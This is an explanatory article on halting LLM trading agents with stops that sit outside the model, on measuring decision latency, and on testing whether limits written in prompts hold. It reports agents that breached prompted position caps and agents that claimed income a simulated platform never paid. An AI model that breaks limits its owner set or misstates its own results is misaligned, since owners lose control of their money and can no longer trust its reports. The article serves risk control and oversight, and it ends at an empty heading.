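# Stopping an AI trading agent without asking the model: stop-losses, circuit breakers and kill switches outside the LLM

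## What an AI trading agent is and what it means to halt it from outside

An AI trading agent is software that uses a large language model (LLM), the kind of program behind ChatGPT and Claude, to read market data and text and decide what to buy or sell. The software then sends those decisions to a broker as orders. Computers were trading decades before LLMs, but the older programs mostly apply fixed formulas to prices and volumes. An LLM agent also reads news, company filings and social media posts, and its owner can direct it in ordinary English. For example, a sample instruction in the *Agentic Trading overview*, a help page from the US retail broker Robinhood, is to buy $100 of a certain stock every time it drops 2% or more within a day.

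An AI trading agent can lose money quickly through a bad decision, a false headline or a slow response, so its owner needs a way to stop it. Halting the agent from outside means relying on code, or on an institution such as a broker or an exchange, that makes no LLM call and that no LLM output can change. A limit written into the prompt ("sell if the loss reaches 5%"), by contrast, depends on the model to apply it. An outside stop still works when the model has misread the situation, which is when an owner most wants it, or is still busy with its last decision.

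### Agents with real accounts

On 27 May 2026 Robinhood (2026) let customers connect their own AI agents to its platform, at first in a beta for shares only. The customer opens a separate account for the agent and puts money in it, and the agent can then place orders without the customer's input on each trade. The Information reported that customers had opened more than 70,000 of these accounts by early July. *Trading Agents or Market Crashers* (Wang and Saxena, 2026) cites a company figure of more than 150,000 by September. Robinhood also launched its own agents in its mobile app that month, according to Asianet Newsable's *HOOD Stock Drops 5% After-Hours*, and it plans to let them research and trade continuously or on a schedule.

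On the late-October earnings call, chief executive Vlad Tenev said that customers held more than $250 million in agentic accounts (金融界, *Robinhood(HOOD.US)Q3电话会*, 2026, in Chinese). Robinhood (2026) reported 28.9 million funded customers and $383 billion in assets at the end of October, so the agentic accounts hold less than 0.1% of the assets. Spread over 150,000 accounts, $250 million is roughly $1,700 each, and probably less, since the number of accounts has presumably grown since September. Many of them look like experiments. Tenev also said that usage and trading were growing faster, though he has an incentive to tell investors so.

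Agents may also trade more kinds of assets than before. *Unbounded Losses, Unchecked Inputs*, a second paper by Wang and Saxena (2026), reports that Robinhood has opened options trading by agents to all its US customers. A US stock option gives its holder the right to buy or sell 100 shares at a fixed price up to a fixed date, and some options positions can lose far more than the initial investment. The paper also cites a September review by StockBrokers.com, which found that 7 of 14 brokers ran their own server for agents. The broker tastytrade accepts agents' orders for options on shares, indices and futures. Crowdfund Insider's *A New Era of Trading* also lists Webull, Public.com, eToro and the crypto exchange Coinbase, which announced "Coinbase for Agents" in June, but not the older brokers E*TRADE and Schwab. The brokers differ in what they enforce, but a human check is often optional.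 Wang and Saxena scored 26 options-trading systems, including 8 broker interfaces, and found that 17 of the 26 can execute a trade with no mandatory human step.

Stopping the agent is largely the customer's job. Robinhood warns on its product page, *Put institutional power to work*, that agentic trading may be "difficult to monitor or stop in real time", and it leaves all risk for the agent's orders with the account holder. Customers will find little to copy in published designs. In their study of 15 academic trading agents, Wang and Saxena found no paper that describes a halt that works without waiting for the LLM. Seven of the 15 have released code, and none of it enforces a stop-loss or a position limit outside the model. This is partly excusable because none of the seven releases contains the part that sends orders. But the most widely used of the academic designs has more than 100,000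 stars on GitHub, and anyone who wants to trade with it has to write that part, including the stops.

### Prices, orders and positions

A stock has two prices at any moment. The bid is the highest price any buyer offers, the ask is the lowest any seller will accept, and the gap between them is the spread. If the bid is $99.98 and the ask is $100.02, the spread is four cents, and somebody who buys a share and immediately sells it loses that amount.

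Suppose a hypothetical agent holds 300 shares bought at $100 each, $30,000 in all, and has a decision latency of 240 seconds, the time between reading the market and sending an order. It decides to sell with a market order, which sells immediately at whatever price buyers are offering. If buyers want 200 shares at $99.98 and the next bid is $99.90, the 300 shares bring in $29,986, $8 less than if all had sold at the first price. That difference is negligible in a calm market, but in a crash, when buyers withdraw, the next bid may be dollars lower.

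A limit order to sell sets the lowest price the seller will accept. With a limit of $99.95, the agent sells 200 shares at $99.98, and the other 100 wait at the exchange as a resting order until a buyer pays $99.95, the order expires or somebody cancels it. Resting orders matter for halting an agent because they stay live after the software that sent them has stopped. If the owner switches off the computer at noon, the account may still sell the other 100 shares by one o'clock.

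The agent in the example is long, meaning it owns the shares and gains when the price rises. The most it can lose is the $30,000. A trader with a short position has borrowed shares and sold them, and must buy them back later. A short position of 300 shares opened at $100 loses $15,000 if the price goes to $150, and the possible loss is unlimited because the price can keep rising. The example's agent uses no margin, which is money the broker lends against the account. US initial margin rules let customers buy stock worth up to twice their own money, so the same $30,000 could carry 600 shares, and a fall to $90 would then cost $6,000 instead of $3,000. The broker may also sell a margin customer's positions without asking if the account no longer covers the loan well enough.

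Volatility is how much a price moves about. The usual measure is the standard deviation of the returns, a return being the percentage change from one price to the next. For n returns r₁ to rₙ with the mean r̄ it is

s = √[ ((r₁ − r̄)² + … + (rₙ − r̄)²) / (n − 1) ]

Suppose a stock returns +1%, −2%, 0%, +2% and −1% on five days. The mean is zero and the squares add up to 10, so daily volatility is √(10/4), or about 1.58%, which is $474 on a $30,000 position. If successive returns are independent, volatility grows with the square root of time. A US trading day of six and a half hours contains 97.5 intervals of 240 seconds, so volatility over one interval is 1.58% divided by √97.5, or 0.16%, which is about $48. On an ordinary day, the agent's four minutes therefore cost very little. In a crash, one fall brings on the next, so returns are no longer independent and the $48 estimate is far too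 low.

### The path of one order

Suppose a headline about fraud at the company appears at 10:00:00, just as the agent reads the market, and the agent ends up selling all 300 shares. *Agentic Trading* (Xia, You and colleagues, 2026), a survey of 185 studies, divides the work of such agents into perception, memory, reasoning and execution. The order can fail at several points along the way, some of which are better places for a stop than others.

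In the first stage, perception, the software collects quotes and text. An agent at Robinhood gets its quotes through a tool call, which is a request in a fixed format that a model can issue. Robinhood's *Trading with your agent* lists a tool that returns real-time prices for up to 20 stocks. Perception is the earliest stage at which a stop can act. Code that compares the latest price with the price a minute ago can detect a sharp fall without any model, and it can freeze the agent's orders before the LLM has processed any of the headline. Wang and Saxena call such a rule a fast path.

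The quotes and the headline then go to the LLM, along with whatever the agent has stored from earlier trades. Recent designs often split the reasoning among several roles (analysts, researchers, a manager, a trader) that pass their conclusions along. In the example, this step takes nearly all of the 240 seconds. The only stop available at this point is an instruction in the prompt, which the model may not follow.

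The model outputs text. Ordinary code turns that text into an order with a stock symbol, a side (buy or sell), a quantity and an order type, and can also stop before sending it. FinAgent Orchestration's *Live Trading with Robinhood*, the manual of a platform that links agents to brokerage accounts, says that a live run on a server with the default configuration goes through every step except sending the orders. A stop in the agent's own code is outside the model only if the model cannot rewrite it, which is not guaranteed. Two of the seven code releases that Wang and Saxena audited run model-written code directly on the host machine, without a sandbox. Code with that much access could in principle change a limit stored in a file alongside it.

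At 10:04:00 the order goes to the broker, usually over the Model Context Protocol (MCP), an open standard that lets models call outside services. Robinhood's tools include one that simulates an order and returns warnings, one that places the order and one that cancels it. The warnings go back to the model and don't block the order. The separate account is a barrier, because the agent can read all of the customer's Robinhood accounts but can trade only in its own. The customer can also disconnect the agent with a tap on the phone. Approval by a person is a barrier only on some settings. According to the product page, Robinhood turns trade approvals on by default, but the help page for outside agents warns that an agent can trade without confirmation if its owner has told it to.

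The broker runs its own checks and may reject the order if the account lacks funds or the order breaks a limit. The model's output cannot alter the broker's code, so these checks are fully outside the model. An order that passes goes to an exchange or to a wholesaler, a firm that fills retail orders itself. The agent or its owner can cancel the order until it executes, though a market order in an open market executes almost immediately. The exchange can also pause trading. Once the order executes, the sale stands, except in rare cases when an exchange cancels an obviously erroneous trade. An owner who learns at 10:05 that the headline was false can only buy the 300 shares back at the 10:05 price.

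### Four different stops

People use "stop", "halt" and "limit" for four things that act on different objects and leave different risks open.

| Stop | Acts on | In the example | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|---|
| Limit on an order | One order, before it reaches the market | A cap of 500 shares per order rejects a mistaken order to buy 3,000 | The 300 shares already in the account can fall to any price |
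| Stop-loss on a position | The shares held | A stop at $95 sells all 300 once the price falls that far, for a planned loss of $1,500 | The agent can buy the shares back at its next decision |
| Halt of the agent | All of the agent's orders | A kill switch blocks new orders and cancels those that have not executed | The 300 shares stay in the account, and each further dollar down costs $300 |
| Pause of the market | Everybody's trading, in one stock or in all | The exchange suspends trading and nobody can sell | The agent keeps running and can trade again when the pause ends |

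The terms are easy to confuse. When traders say "stop", they mean a stop-loss order. Programmers call a rule in their own software a "circuit breaker", but in the markets the term means a pause in trading imposed by the exchange.

None of the four can replace another. Suppose the owner halts the agent at $95 but keeps the position, and the stock falls to $80. The total loss is $6,000, of which $4,500 came after the halt, while the agent did nothing. To get out, the owner has to flatten the account, which means closing all open positions. This requires a person or a supervisor, a separate program with no LLM in it that watches the positions, and either may end up selling at the bottom.

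Stops can also interfere with each other. A kill switch that cancels every waiting order also cancels the stop-loss if the stop-loss is an order waiting at the broker or the exchange. A cap of 100 shares per order keeps a mistaken purchase small, but it also splits the agent's exit from 300 shares into three orders. If the agent sends one order per decision, the last goes out after 12 minutes. During a market pause, the stop-loss at $95 cannot sell anything. If trading resumes at $88, the shares sell for about $88 and the owner loses about $3,600 instead of the planned $1,500.

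### What "deterministic" promises

A rule is deterministic if the same inputs always give the same result, as with "Sell 300 shares when the last price is $95 or lower." An LLM is usually not deterministic, because the software picks each word partly at random from the probabilities that the model computes. The same headline can therefore lead to a sale on one run and no trade on the next. The main benefit of a deterministic rule is that the owner can test it in advance, for example by running it over last year's prices to see on which days it would have sold.

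A predictable rule can still be a bad one. For a stock with a daily volatility of 1.58%, a stop set 1% below the previous day's close would trigger on about a quarter of ordinary days, counting only closing prices and assuming returns follow a bell curve around zero. If a faulty data feed reports $9.95 instead of $99.50, the rule to sell at $95 will sell a healthy position every time. The rule also determines when the order is sent, but not the price it gets. Predictability can also be a drawback in itself. Wang and Saxena point out that where an agent dominates the trading in one options contract, a trader who watches public trade reports can work out the agent's fixed rules, though this hardly matters for 300 shares of a large company.

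Determinism alone does not put a stop outside the model. An LLM configured to always give the same answer to the same prompt would still need its 240 seconds, and whoever writes the headline would still be writing part of its input. The stop at $95 takes only a price as input, so someone would have to move the price or corrupt the feed to trigger it falsely.

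## Measuring how long the agent takes to react

The value of an outside stop depends on how slowly the agent reacts without one. Reaction time runs from a market event to the moment the agent sends its order to the broker. Decision latency, 240 seconds in the example, covers only the part after the agent has read the market. Reaction time also includes any wait before that, because the agent reads no new prices while it is making a decision or idle until its next scheduled run.

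### The parts of the delay

The owner can time each step by having the software log the time, in milliseconds, whenever one step ends and the next begins.

| Part | Clock starts when | Clock stops when | What makes it slow |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wait for the next decision | The price moves or the headline appears | The agent asks for new data | Long rounds, or a schedule with gaps |
| Data retrieval | The first request goes out | The last reply arrives | A slow news service |
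| Inference | A prompt goes to the model | The answer is complete | Long reasoning, or a queue at the provider |
| Messages between sub-agents | One role's answer is complete | The next role's prompt goes out | Extra rounds of debate |
| Parsing | The final answer arrives | The code has a valid order | Malformed output that forces a new call |
| Retries | A call fails | A repeated call succeeds | Outages and rate limits |
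| Order call | The order leaves the agent's code | The broker acknowledges it | A customer who has to approve the trade |

Every time stamp in the log should come from the same clock, since the clocks on two computers can differ by a second or more. Quotes should also be checked against the exchange's time stamp, because some free price feeds run 15 minutes late. An agent using such a feed works with old prices however fast it reacts.

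When steps run one after another, their latencies add up. *Toward Reliable Design of LLM-Enabled Agentic Workflows* (2026) models the expected latency of a chain of agents as the sum of each agent's expected latency. Steps that run in parallel take as long as the slowest one. *Latency and Cost of Multi-Agent Intelligent Tutoring at Scale* (2026), which studies a tutoring system that calls three agents at once, compares this to rolling three dice and keeping the highest, which averages 4.96, compared with 3.5 for a single die. If a trading agent consults four analysts in parallel and each has a 5% chance of being slow, the stage is slow 19% of the time.

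Tools can account for as much of an agent's reaction time as LLM inference, or more. In *From LLM Inference to Agentic Workloads*, Chang, Zhou and colleagues (2026) timed ten agent applications, including coding and web browsing but not trading. Their controlled runs averaged about 14 LLM calls and 25 tool calls per request. In five of the ten applications, tools and their environments took most of the time or about as much as the model. The bottleneck also varied between requests, so an average breakdown can mislead.

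Timing each part first also keeps an owner from speeding up one that takes little of the total time. The trading agent in *Agent Memory with Episodic Retrieval for Financial Decision-Making* (2026) looks up similar past situations in 0.006 seconds instead of about 3.1, a 500-fold speedup. This would save only 1.3% of a 240-second round with one such lookup.

### From the shock to the order

Suppose the agent reads prices only at the start of a round, needs 240 seconds to reach an order, and then begins the next round at once. A shock hits u seconds into a round. The current round continues on the old prices, so the agent first sees the new ones after 240 − u seconds, and then needs another 240 to act on them:

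delay = (240 − u) + 240 = 480 − u

If the shock is equally likely at any moment, u averages 120 and the delay averages 360 seconds. The worst case is 480 seconds, when the shock comes just after the agent has read the market, and the best is 240. An agent that starts a round every P seconds and takes L seconds to finish it (L no longer than P) reacts after P/2 + L seconds on average and P + L at worst. If the example's agent ran once an hour, the average would be 34 minutes and the worst case 64.

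During the wait, the agent also sends the order it was already working out. If the old prices looked cheap, it buys while prices are falling. *Reflex First, Reflect Later* (2025) describes the same problem in simulated rescue work, where an agent that thinks between observing and acting is likely to act on stale information.

Most tests leave out the effect of this delay because the simulation pauses while the model runs. *The World Won't Wait* (2026) warns that game scores from such tests may not predict performance when the game keeps moving. *Reflex First, Reflect Later* corrects for this by advancing the simulator as many frames as would have passed while the model was running. An owner who tests a trading agent on past prices can do the equivalent by filling each order at the price recorded 240 seconds after the one given to the model.

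### What the delay costs

For a stock with a daily volatility of 2%, the square-root rule gives a standard deviation of about 0.2% over 240 seconds, or $61 on the $30,000 position. Over the average delay of 360 seconds, it is $74. The price is about as likely to rise as to fall in that time, so on ordinary days the delay costs roughly nothing on average.

In a crash where the price falls 9% at a steady pace over five minutes, a 240-second delay costs 7.2%, or about $2,160, roughly 35 times the ordinary figure. That is the loss if the agent reads the market just as the fall begins. If the fall begins at a random point in a round, the agent has only a one-in-four chance of sending its order before the five minutes are over. If the price then stays down, the average loss is about $2,630, out of a possible $2,700.

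Even this is optimistic, because a price that has only just begun to fall gives the agent no reason to sell. If the agent waits for a 3% drop, which takes 100 seconds, it places its order after 340 seconds at the earliest. A five-minute crash is over by then. The agent may also sell just as the price starts to recover. In the US flash crash of 2010, prices fell about 9%, as Wang and Saxena note, and recovered within the hour.

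### Why the slowest rounds matter more than the median

So far every round has lasted 240 seconds. Suppose instead that 95 rounds in 100 take 240 seconds and the other five take 900. The median is still 240, but the five slow rounds fill 16% of the total time, so a shock has about a one in six chance of landing in one of them. The average wait until the next reading is

mean of L² ÷ (2 × mean of L) = 95,220 ÷ 546 ≈ 174 seconds

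and the round after that takes 273 seconds on average. The mean reaction time rises from 360 to about 447 seconds, and the worst case, two slow rounds in a row, from 8 minutes to 30.

Rounds this slow are realistic for agents that debate. *Reaching Agreement Among Reasoning LLM Agents* (2025) reports how long groups of models took to answer test questions under heavy load. On general-knowledge questions, the 99th percentile (the time that only one run in a hundred exceeds) was 328 seconds with at most four rounds of discussion and 681 seconds with at most six. Ending the discussion once enough of the models agreed reduced it to 286 seconds. Trading prompts will give different numbers, but capping debate rounds looks like an easy way to shorten the slowest runs.

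The model provider also adds variation to the agent's reaction time. *What Limits Agentic Systems Efficiency?* (2025) timed calls to four providers over five days and found that delays varied widely between calls, in a pattern that changed from day to day. OpenAI's priority processing, a separate service tier, reduced both the delay and its spread in a three-day test. A measurement taken on one quiet evening therefore does not reliably predict the delay at Monday's market open.

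The owner also needs many rounds to observe the slowest reactions. Five rounds have a 77% chance of including none of the slowest 5%. For a 95% chance of catching at least one of the slowest 1%, the owner needs about 300 rounds. At 240 seconds each, these take 20 hours, or three trading days.

### Outages and rate limits

A round has no fixed length when a call fails. Providers limit how many requests, or how much text, a customer can send per minute, and they reject calls above that rate limit. The client software then usually waits and tries again, doubling the wait each time. Six retries after waits of 1, 2, 4, 8, 16 and 32 seconds add 63 seconds to a round. A call that hangs can cause a longer delay than one that the provider rejects. With a timeout of ten minutes and two retries, the software can wait half an hour before it reports a failure.

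The more calls a round has, the more likely it is that one will fail. *Toward Reliable Design of LLM-Enabled Agentic Workflows* models the reliability of a chain as the product of the reliabilities of its steps. If a round has 14 calls and each succeeds at the first attempt 99.5% of the time, all 14 do so in 93% of rounds, and about one round in 15 needs a retry. The formula assumes that failures are independent, but in an outage they are not, so the retries fail too.

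Serious outages of LLM services are common enough to study in large numbers. *Enhancing reliability in AI inference services* (2025) sorts 156 high-severity incidents into failures of infrastructure, model configuration, inference software and operations. *An Empirical Study of Production Incidents in Generative AI Cloud Services* (2025) covers Microsoft's services and finds that infrastructure is the main cause. These faults are on the provider's side, so changing the agent's prompt can't fix them. Assuming a provider is available 99.5% of the time, the agent is without its model for about eight hours of US trading time a year, probably in a few long stretches. These outages may even coincide with a market crash if thousands of agents send extra calls at once, though this is a guess.

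A second model provider helps if the software switches to it after, say, 30 seconds instead of ten minutes. The log should keep failed rounds and count their reaction time as infinite, because dropping them makes the agent look fastest in the hours when it did not work. If two rounds in 100 never finish, the agent has no finite 99th-percentile reaction time, and the owner should plan for a model that does not answer.

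### TradingAgents and the daily strategy

The 240 seconds in the example come from Wang and Saxena, who timed TradingAgents, the most widely used of the academic designs. The median across five complete runs was over 240 seconds. They used the fastest configuration, with the smallest model it supports and the shortest reasoning, so the figure is a lower bound. It also excludes the time to place an order, because the release has no order call. The original paper, *TradingAgents* (2024), uses quick models for summaries and data retrieval and slower reasoning models for decisions and reports, so an owner who follows it should expect longer rounds. Five runs are too few to show how long the slowest rounds take.

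Wang and Saxena collected typical reaction times from the literature: under 0.1 milliseconds for high-frequency trading, under 0.1 seconds for algorithmic trading in general, about one second for intraday trading and about ten seconds for strategies that hold positions for a day or more. TradingAgents takes at least 24 times as long as the slowest of these.

A daily strategy doesn't need to react within ten seconds when it is choosing trades. In *The Price of Thought*, Chen and Wang (2026) had models use news published before 9:00 to rank 100 US stocks each trading day for purchase at the open, and held each selection for five days. In a strategy like that, taking four minutes to think before the open does no harm.

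The risk comes from the position the strategy holds after each decision. If the agent decides only at 9:05 each morning, it acts on a 10:00 headline about fraud 23 hours later. If the stock has fallen 30% by then, the owner has lost $9,000, almost none of it because of the 240 seconds of decision latency.

A better argument for slowness is that an agent that trades once a day loses nothing in a crash that reverses within the hour, while one that reacts after six minutes sells near the low. For somebody who owns 300 shares of a large company without margin, sitting out sudden falls is a defensible policy. It works badly when the news behind the fall is true, and also on margin, since the broker may sell before the recovery. Nobody, including the model, can reliably tell in the first five minutes whether the fall will reverse, but a fixed rule can freeze the agent's orders without that information.

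### What a faster model would change

Suppose inference takes 200 of the 240 seconds in each round. A model ten times as fast cuts the round to 60 seconds, and an infinitely fast one cuts it to 40. With 60-second rounds, the agent reacts after 90 seconds on average and loses $810 in the steady 9% fall instead of about $2,630. This assumes that it sells on the first reading after the fall begins and that the faster model decides as well as the slow one.

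Smaller models often don't. *Win Fast or Lose Slow* (Kang, Zhang et al., 2025) tests models from one family in a simulated market where faster agents get better prices. The table shows some of the results. "Bits" is how precisely the computer stores the model's numbers, and fewer bits make a model faster but cruder.

| Model | Response time | Return in one day |
|---|---|---|
| 14 billion parameters, 16 bits | 1.30 s | +17.2% |
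| 14 billion, 8 bits | 0.80 s | +23.1% |
| 14 billion, a fifth of layers at 4 bits | 0.71 s | +26.5% |
| 14 billion, two fifths of layers at 4 bits | 0.62 s | +12.9% |
| 7 billion, 16 bits | 0.62 s | −3.3% |
| 7 billion, 8 bits | 0.39 s | −12.9% |

Higher speed raised returns until it made the decisions worse, and for the weaker model more speed coincided with larger losses. The returns are not credible as forecasts because they come from two stocks on a single day, 5 August 2024, and the simulation rewards speed by design. The response times are still informative. One call to a small model takes about a second, so most of the four minutes that TradingAgents needs presumably comes from the number and length of its calls.

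Reducing the model's reasoning also saves time, and it may not reduce returns much. Chen and Wang compared no or minimal reasoning with low reasoning in three model families, on 241 trading days in 2024. The extra reasoning brought no reliable gain after trading costs in any of nine comparisons. In one repeated test, on news with the company names removed, it lowered DeepSeek's return by 0.09 percentage points a day. The study could easily have missed a real benefit, since it could reliably detect only effects of at least 0.06 to 0.19 points a day. Its simulator also ignores latency, and ranking stocks before the open is a different task from judging a crash. *Agents Are Not Algorithms* (Cheng and colleagues, 2026), a simulator study that Chen and Wang cite, varied both the reasoning and the speed of the market and found a trade-off between decision quality and latency.

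Some designs pair a fast model with a slow one to get both speed and careful reasoning. Xia and colleagues describe trading systems that react quickly to routine decisions and send hard cases to slower reasoning. In *Real-Time Reasoning Agents in Evolving Environments* (2025), a combination of the two beat either alone in three simple games as difficulty and time pressure rose. *Learning to Reason in Real-Time* (2026) attributes part of models' weakness under time pressure to training in environments that wait for them, and proposes training against a running clock. These methods will probably make agents quicker, but the fast model is still an LLM, which can misread a headline or lose its connection.

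Kang and colleagues also used ordinary code to watch the market. In their simulation, the code checks the market every second and calls the LLM only when the gap between bid and ask passes a threshold. A fast path works the same way but doesn't call the LLM. Faster decisions by the model may even do harm once many agents hold the same stock. In Wang and Saxena's simulation, agents made a crash deeper when they decided every 60 seconds instead of every 240.

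## Testing whether a limit written in the prompt holds

An owner who wants to cap the agent's losses will probably start with the prompt, because adding a sentence there is easy. Suppose the owner of the example's agent writes: "Never hold more than 400 shares. Sell everything if the loss reaches 5%." The agent still needs 240 seconds for each decision, but these instructions may be enough if the owner can accept that delay and the model obeys them. Tests so far suggest that models follow such rules most of the time, which is much weaker protection than a limit that always holds.

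### Finding breaches in the order log

To test a prompted limit, the owner turns it into a calculation that a short script can run on the broker's records.

| Limit in the prompt | What the script computes | What counts as a breach |
|---|---|---|
| Hold at most 400 shares | Shares held, plus unfilled buy orders, plus the new order | A total above 400 |
| Sell everything if the loss reaches 5% | The price at each reading of the market | A reading of $95 or lower with no order to sell all 300 shares in that round |
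| Stop buying after losing $1,500 in a day | The day's loss at the time of each buy order | Any buy order after the loss reaches $1,500 |

Unfilled orders are easy to forget. If the agent holds 300 shares, has an unfilled order to buy 80 and orders another 60, it will own 440 once both orders fill. Breaches of the 5% rule need a different search, because the agent breaks that rule by not sending an order.

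The script should ignore the agent's own account of its trades. *What LLM Trading Agents Actually Do in Production* (Barton, Constantakis and colleagues, 2026) describes agents that reported income from funding payments on a simulated platform that made no such payments.

Most rounds don't test the limit. An agent that holds 300 shares and has no reason to buy will stay under a 400-share cap even if the cap isn't in its prompt. The owner should therefore divide the number of breaches by the number of rounds in which the agent had reason to exceed the limit. Such rounds are rare in normal trading, but the owner can create them in a paper account (one with simulated money) by starting the agent with 390 shares and giving it good news about the company. Each case needs several runs because a model's choices can vary even when the situation is the same. When Barton and colleagues replayed the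 same situations three times and gave the models no option to stay out, Claude Fable 5 changed its choice of asset or direction in 35% of cases, and two Qwen models did so in 90% to 95%.

If an agent has had n chances to break a rule and never has, its true breach rate could still be as high as about 3/n (at 95% confidence). After 30 chances without a breach, the rate could still be as high as 10%. Even at a rate of 1%, an agent that runs into its limit 100 times has a 63% chance of breaking it at least once.

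### Models that know the rule and get the sum wrong

*LiveMACE* (Zhao, Fu and colleagues, 2026) tested whether five LLMs obeyed limits written in their prompt. From 13 April to 13 May 2026, the models traded 17 US stocks and six cryptocurrencies with simulated money at live prices, making decisions every four hours. The prompt contained hard rules, including a maximum leverage of five and a cap on the share of any single asset, as well as lower-priority preferences. A program checked each decision against the rules.

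| Model | Hard-rule pass rate | Return over the month |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 88.8% | +3.5% |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 87.7% | +5.8% |
| Grok 4.20 | 83.4% | +3.1% |
| GPT-5.4 | 68.2% | +5.7% |
| Qwen3-Max | 61.3% | +4.4% |

The returns give no hint of who kept the rules. DeepSeek and GPT-5.4 earned almost the same, with pass rates nearly 20 points apart.

Many of the breaches, especially by GPT-5.4 and Qwen3-Max, were of the cap on a single asset. Often the model took the cap into account but wrongly combined its holdings, its new orders and the price changes since. For example, suppose the agent has $30,000 in cash besides its 300 shares, and its prompt allows at most 55% of the account in one stock. The price rises from $100 to $110 and the agent wants 20 more shares. The order would bring the position to 55.9% of the account, which is over the cap, but the agent would get 53.7% if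 it still valued its 300 shares at the old price.

DeepSeek had the opposite problem. Many of its decisions followed the rules, even though its explanations showed little checking and sometimes relied on wrong figures for its own portfolio. An owner who read only the explanations would have misjudged both kinds of model.

Newer models may calculate better than these five. But all five made money that month, so the pass rates may not hold in a market crash.

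### A claim that goes further than its source

*Beyond Forecasting* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) says that models "frequently ignored" the risk guidance in their prompts and that only hard-coded limits held. It attributes this finding to *Prediction Arena* (Zhang, Liu and colleagues, 2026), in which six LLMs each received $10,000 to trade on Kalshi, an exchange for contracts that pay $1 if an event happens. Over 57 days the models lost between 16.0% and 30.8%. Their prompts included advice on position sizes and encouraged them to trade only when they expected a profit. Separately, code limited each market to 15% of the account and rejected orders that the account could not pay for.

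The losses don't show that the models ignored the advice, because a model that estimates probabilities badly can calculate an expected profit, follow the advice and still lose. The same six models lost an average of 22.6% on Kalshi but only 1.1% on another exchange, Polymarket, with a variant of the same prompt. *Prediction Arena* describes the prompts, the limits and the returns, but doesn't count how often a model disregarded the advice. Counting would be hard because an order log doesn't record whether a model sized a trade according to its "conviction". The 15% cap held because code rejected larger orders.

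The citation doesn't establish the claim, though it may well be true. Wang and colleagues also recommend their own design, which enforces its limits outside the prompt. In their replay of archived forecasts, it returned 15.9% on 42 trades, while a policy of trading on every promising forecast lost 10.7%. The replay can't establish the claim either, because none of the policies they compared had the same limits written into a prompt.

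### Six months of records from two fleets

The largest body of evidence comes from Barton and colleagues at DX Research Group, which built and ran two systems of trading agents in 2026.

| | DX Terminal Pro | DXAP |
|---|---|---|
| Period | 26 February to 18 March | 8 June to 15 August, and still running |
| Market | 12 memecoins (joke cryptocurrencies) | About 100 perpetual futures |
| Money | Real, 4,984 ether deposited | Mostly simulated, $10,000 per account |
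| Agents | 3,505 | 500 to 599 in all, 91 to 117 active at a time |
| Model | Qwen3-235B | Mostly Qwen3.7-plus |
| Decisions | 7.5 million model calls | 231,638 turns, some with several calls |
| Trades | About 300,000 blockchain actions | 14,596 fills |

In both systems, the owner sets five sliders (trading frequency, risk tolerance, trade size, holding style and diversification) and can add a strategy in plain text. Software turns both into a prompt. *Operating-Layer Controls for Onchain Language-Model Agents Under Real Capital* (2026), an earlier paper by the same group, describes the checks that DX Terminal Pro applies to the model's answer before a trade, and argues that an agent's reliability depends on this whole system, not only the model.

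The liquidation data come from DXAP. A perpetual future is a contract that follows an asset's price, never expires and allows leverage, so $1,000 of margin can support a $5,000 position. If losses use up nearly all of the margin, the exchange liquidates the position, or closes it by force. The liquidation distance is how far the price can move against the position before that happens, which is just under 20% at a leverage of five. Of the 6,400 positions that closed between 8 June and 24 July, 205 (3.2%) ended in liquidation, and these accounted for 74% of the gross losses.

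Models often get their exposure wrong. DX Research Group tested a prompt that required the model to compute and state its liquidation distance before opening a position. Agents stated the distance in 45.0% of the turns in which they opened a position, and they chose the same sizes whether or not they stated it. Of the positions with a stated distance, 5.8% ended in liquidation, compared with 1.2% of the others.

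### Why stating the distance need not cause the losses

The agents were not randomly assigned to state the distance or omit it, so the two groups may have differed in other ways. Barton and colleagues interpret the statement as a sign of aggressive intent, because an agent about to take a big risk has more reason to mention liquidation.

One group of agents in the same data could account for most of the gap. Momentum traders (agents that buy what has been rising) with the frequency slider at its maximum held about 11% of all positions but had 128 of the 205 liquidations. About 18% of their positions were liquidated, compared with 1.4% of all others. If every position in this group came with a stated distance, and stating it had no effect, the liquidation rate would be about 5.5% with a statement and 1.4% without, close to the observed 5.8% and 1.2%. The actual overlap between this group and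 the positions with a stated distance is probably smaller, but the comparison still can't prove much about cause and effect.

Each time an agent is about to open a position, a proper test would decide by coin toss whether the prompt asks for the distance. Liquidations are too rare for one owner to use as the outcome. To have an 80% chance of detecting a fall in the liquidation rate from 3.2% to 1.6%, the test would need about 1,400 positions in each group, and more if many open on the same day and share the same market. Position size is a much better outcome because it can be measured on every trade.

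Barton and colleagues examined size and found no difference, which is stronger evidence than the liquidation rates. They call this the record's most consequential negative result for control by prompt. That seems too strong, because the instruction asked for a number and set no limit on it. "State your liquidation distance" is a weaker instruction than "do not open a position with a liquidation distance below 25%", and the agents may have calculated the distance without using it to decide what to trade.

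### What the agents followed instead

When owners specified a leverage in their strategy text, the agents' actual leverage followed it closely (a rank correlation of 0.84). Each step on the risk slider also added about 0.4 to the leverage. But the agents did not adjust their leverage to market volatility. Median leverage was 5.0 in both the calmest sixth of positions and the most volatile sixth, while the liquidation rate rose from 0.7% in the calmest to 4.3% in the most volatile.

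An agent's slider settings and written instructions can also contradict each other. On DX Terminal Pro, agents usually followed the sliders. Those at the lowest activity setting traded in 3.95% of calls instead of 1.51% when their written instructions urged them to trade, which was still close to the slider's pace. On DXAP, agents routinely followed the written instructions over the frequency slider. An owner can't tell from the settings screen which one the agent will follow, and a slider that only adds words to the prompt is still a limit written in the prompt.

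A change to a limit in the prompt may not take effect immediately either. One DXAP agent opened 31 of its 32 positions under a strategy its owner had already deleted, and was still citing that strategy three weeks later. Agents with a memory can copy an old rule into their notes, so an owner who tightens a limit should also search the memory for the old limit.

Rules attached to the order did better. Barton and colleagues calculated that adding a stop 2% away and a profit target 4% away to every position would have gained 0.39% more per position than the agents achieved. About 60% of this gain came from avoiding disasters. The simulation fills orders without slippage (the gap between the expected price and the price received), which makes stops look more effective than they would be in practice. Even the best exit rule did not make the fleet profitable. Code can also fail, and in one 48-hour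 period an error left 24 of 35 new positions without their protective orders.

The record has other weaknesses. DXAP's simulated exchange liquidates positions about half as readily as a real one, nearly all active agents used one model, and the laboratory is studying its own product. To its credit, the laboratory lists three earlier findings it has retracted.

### A reminder against an enforced check

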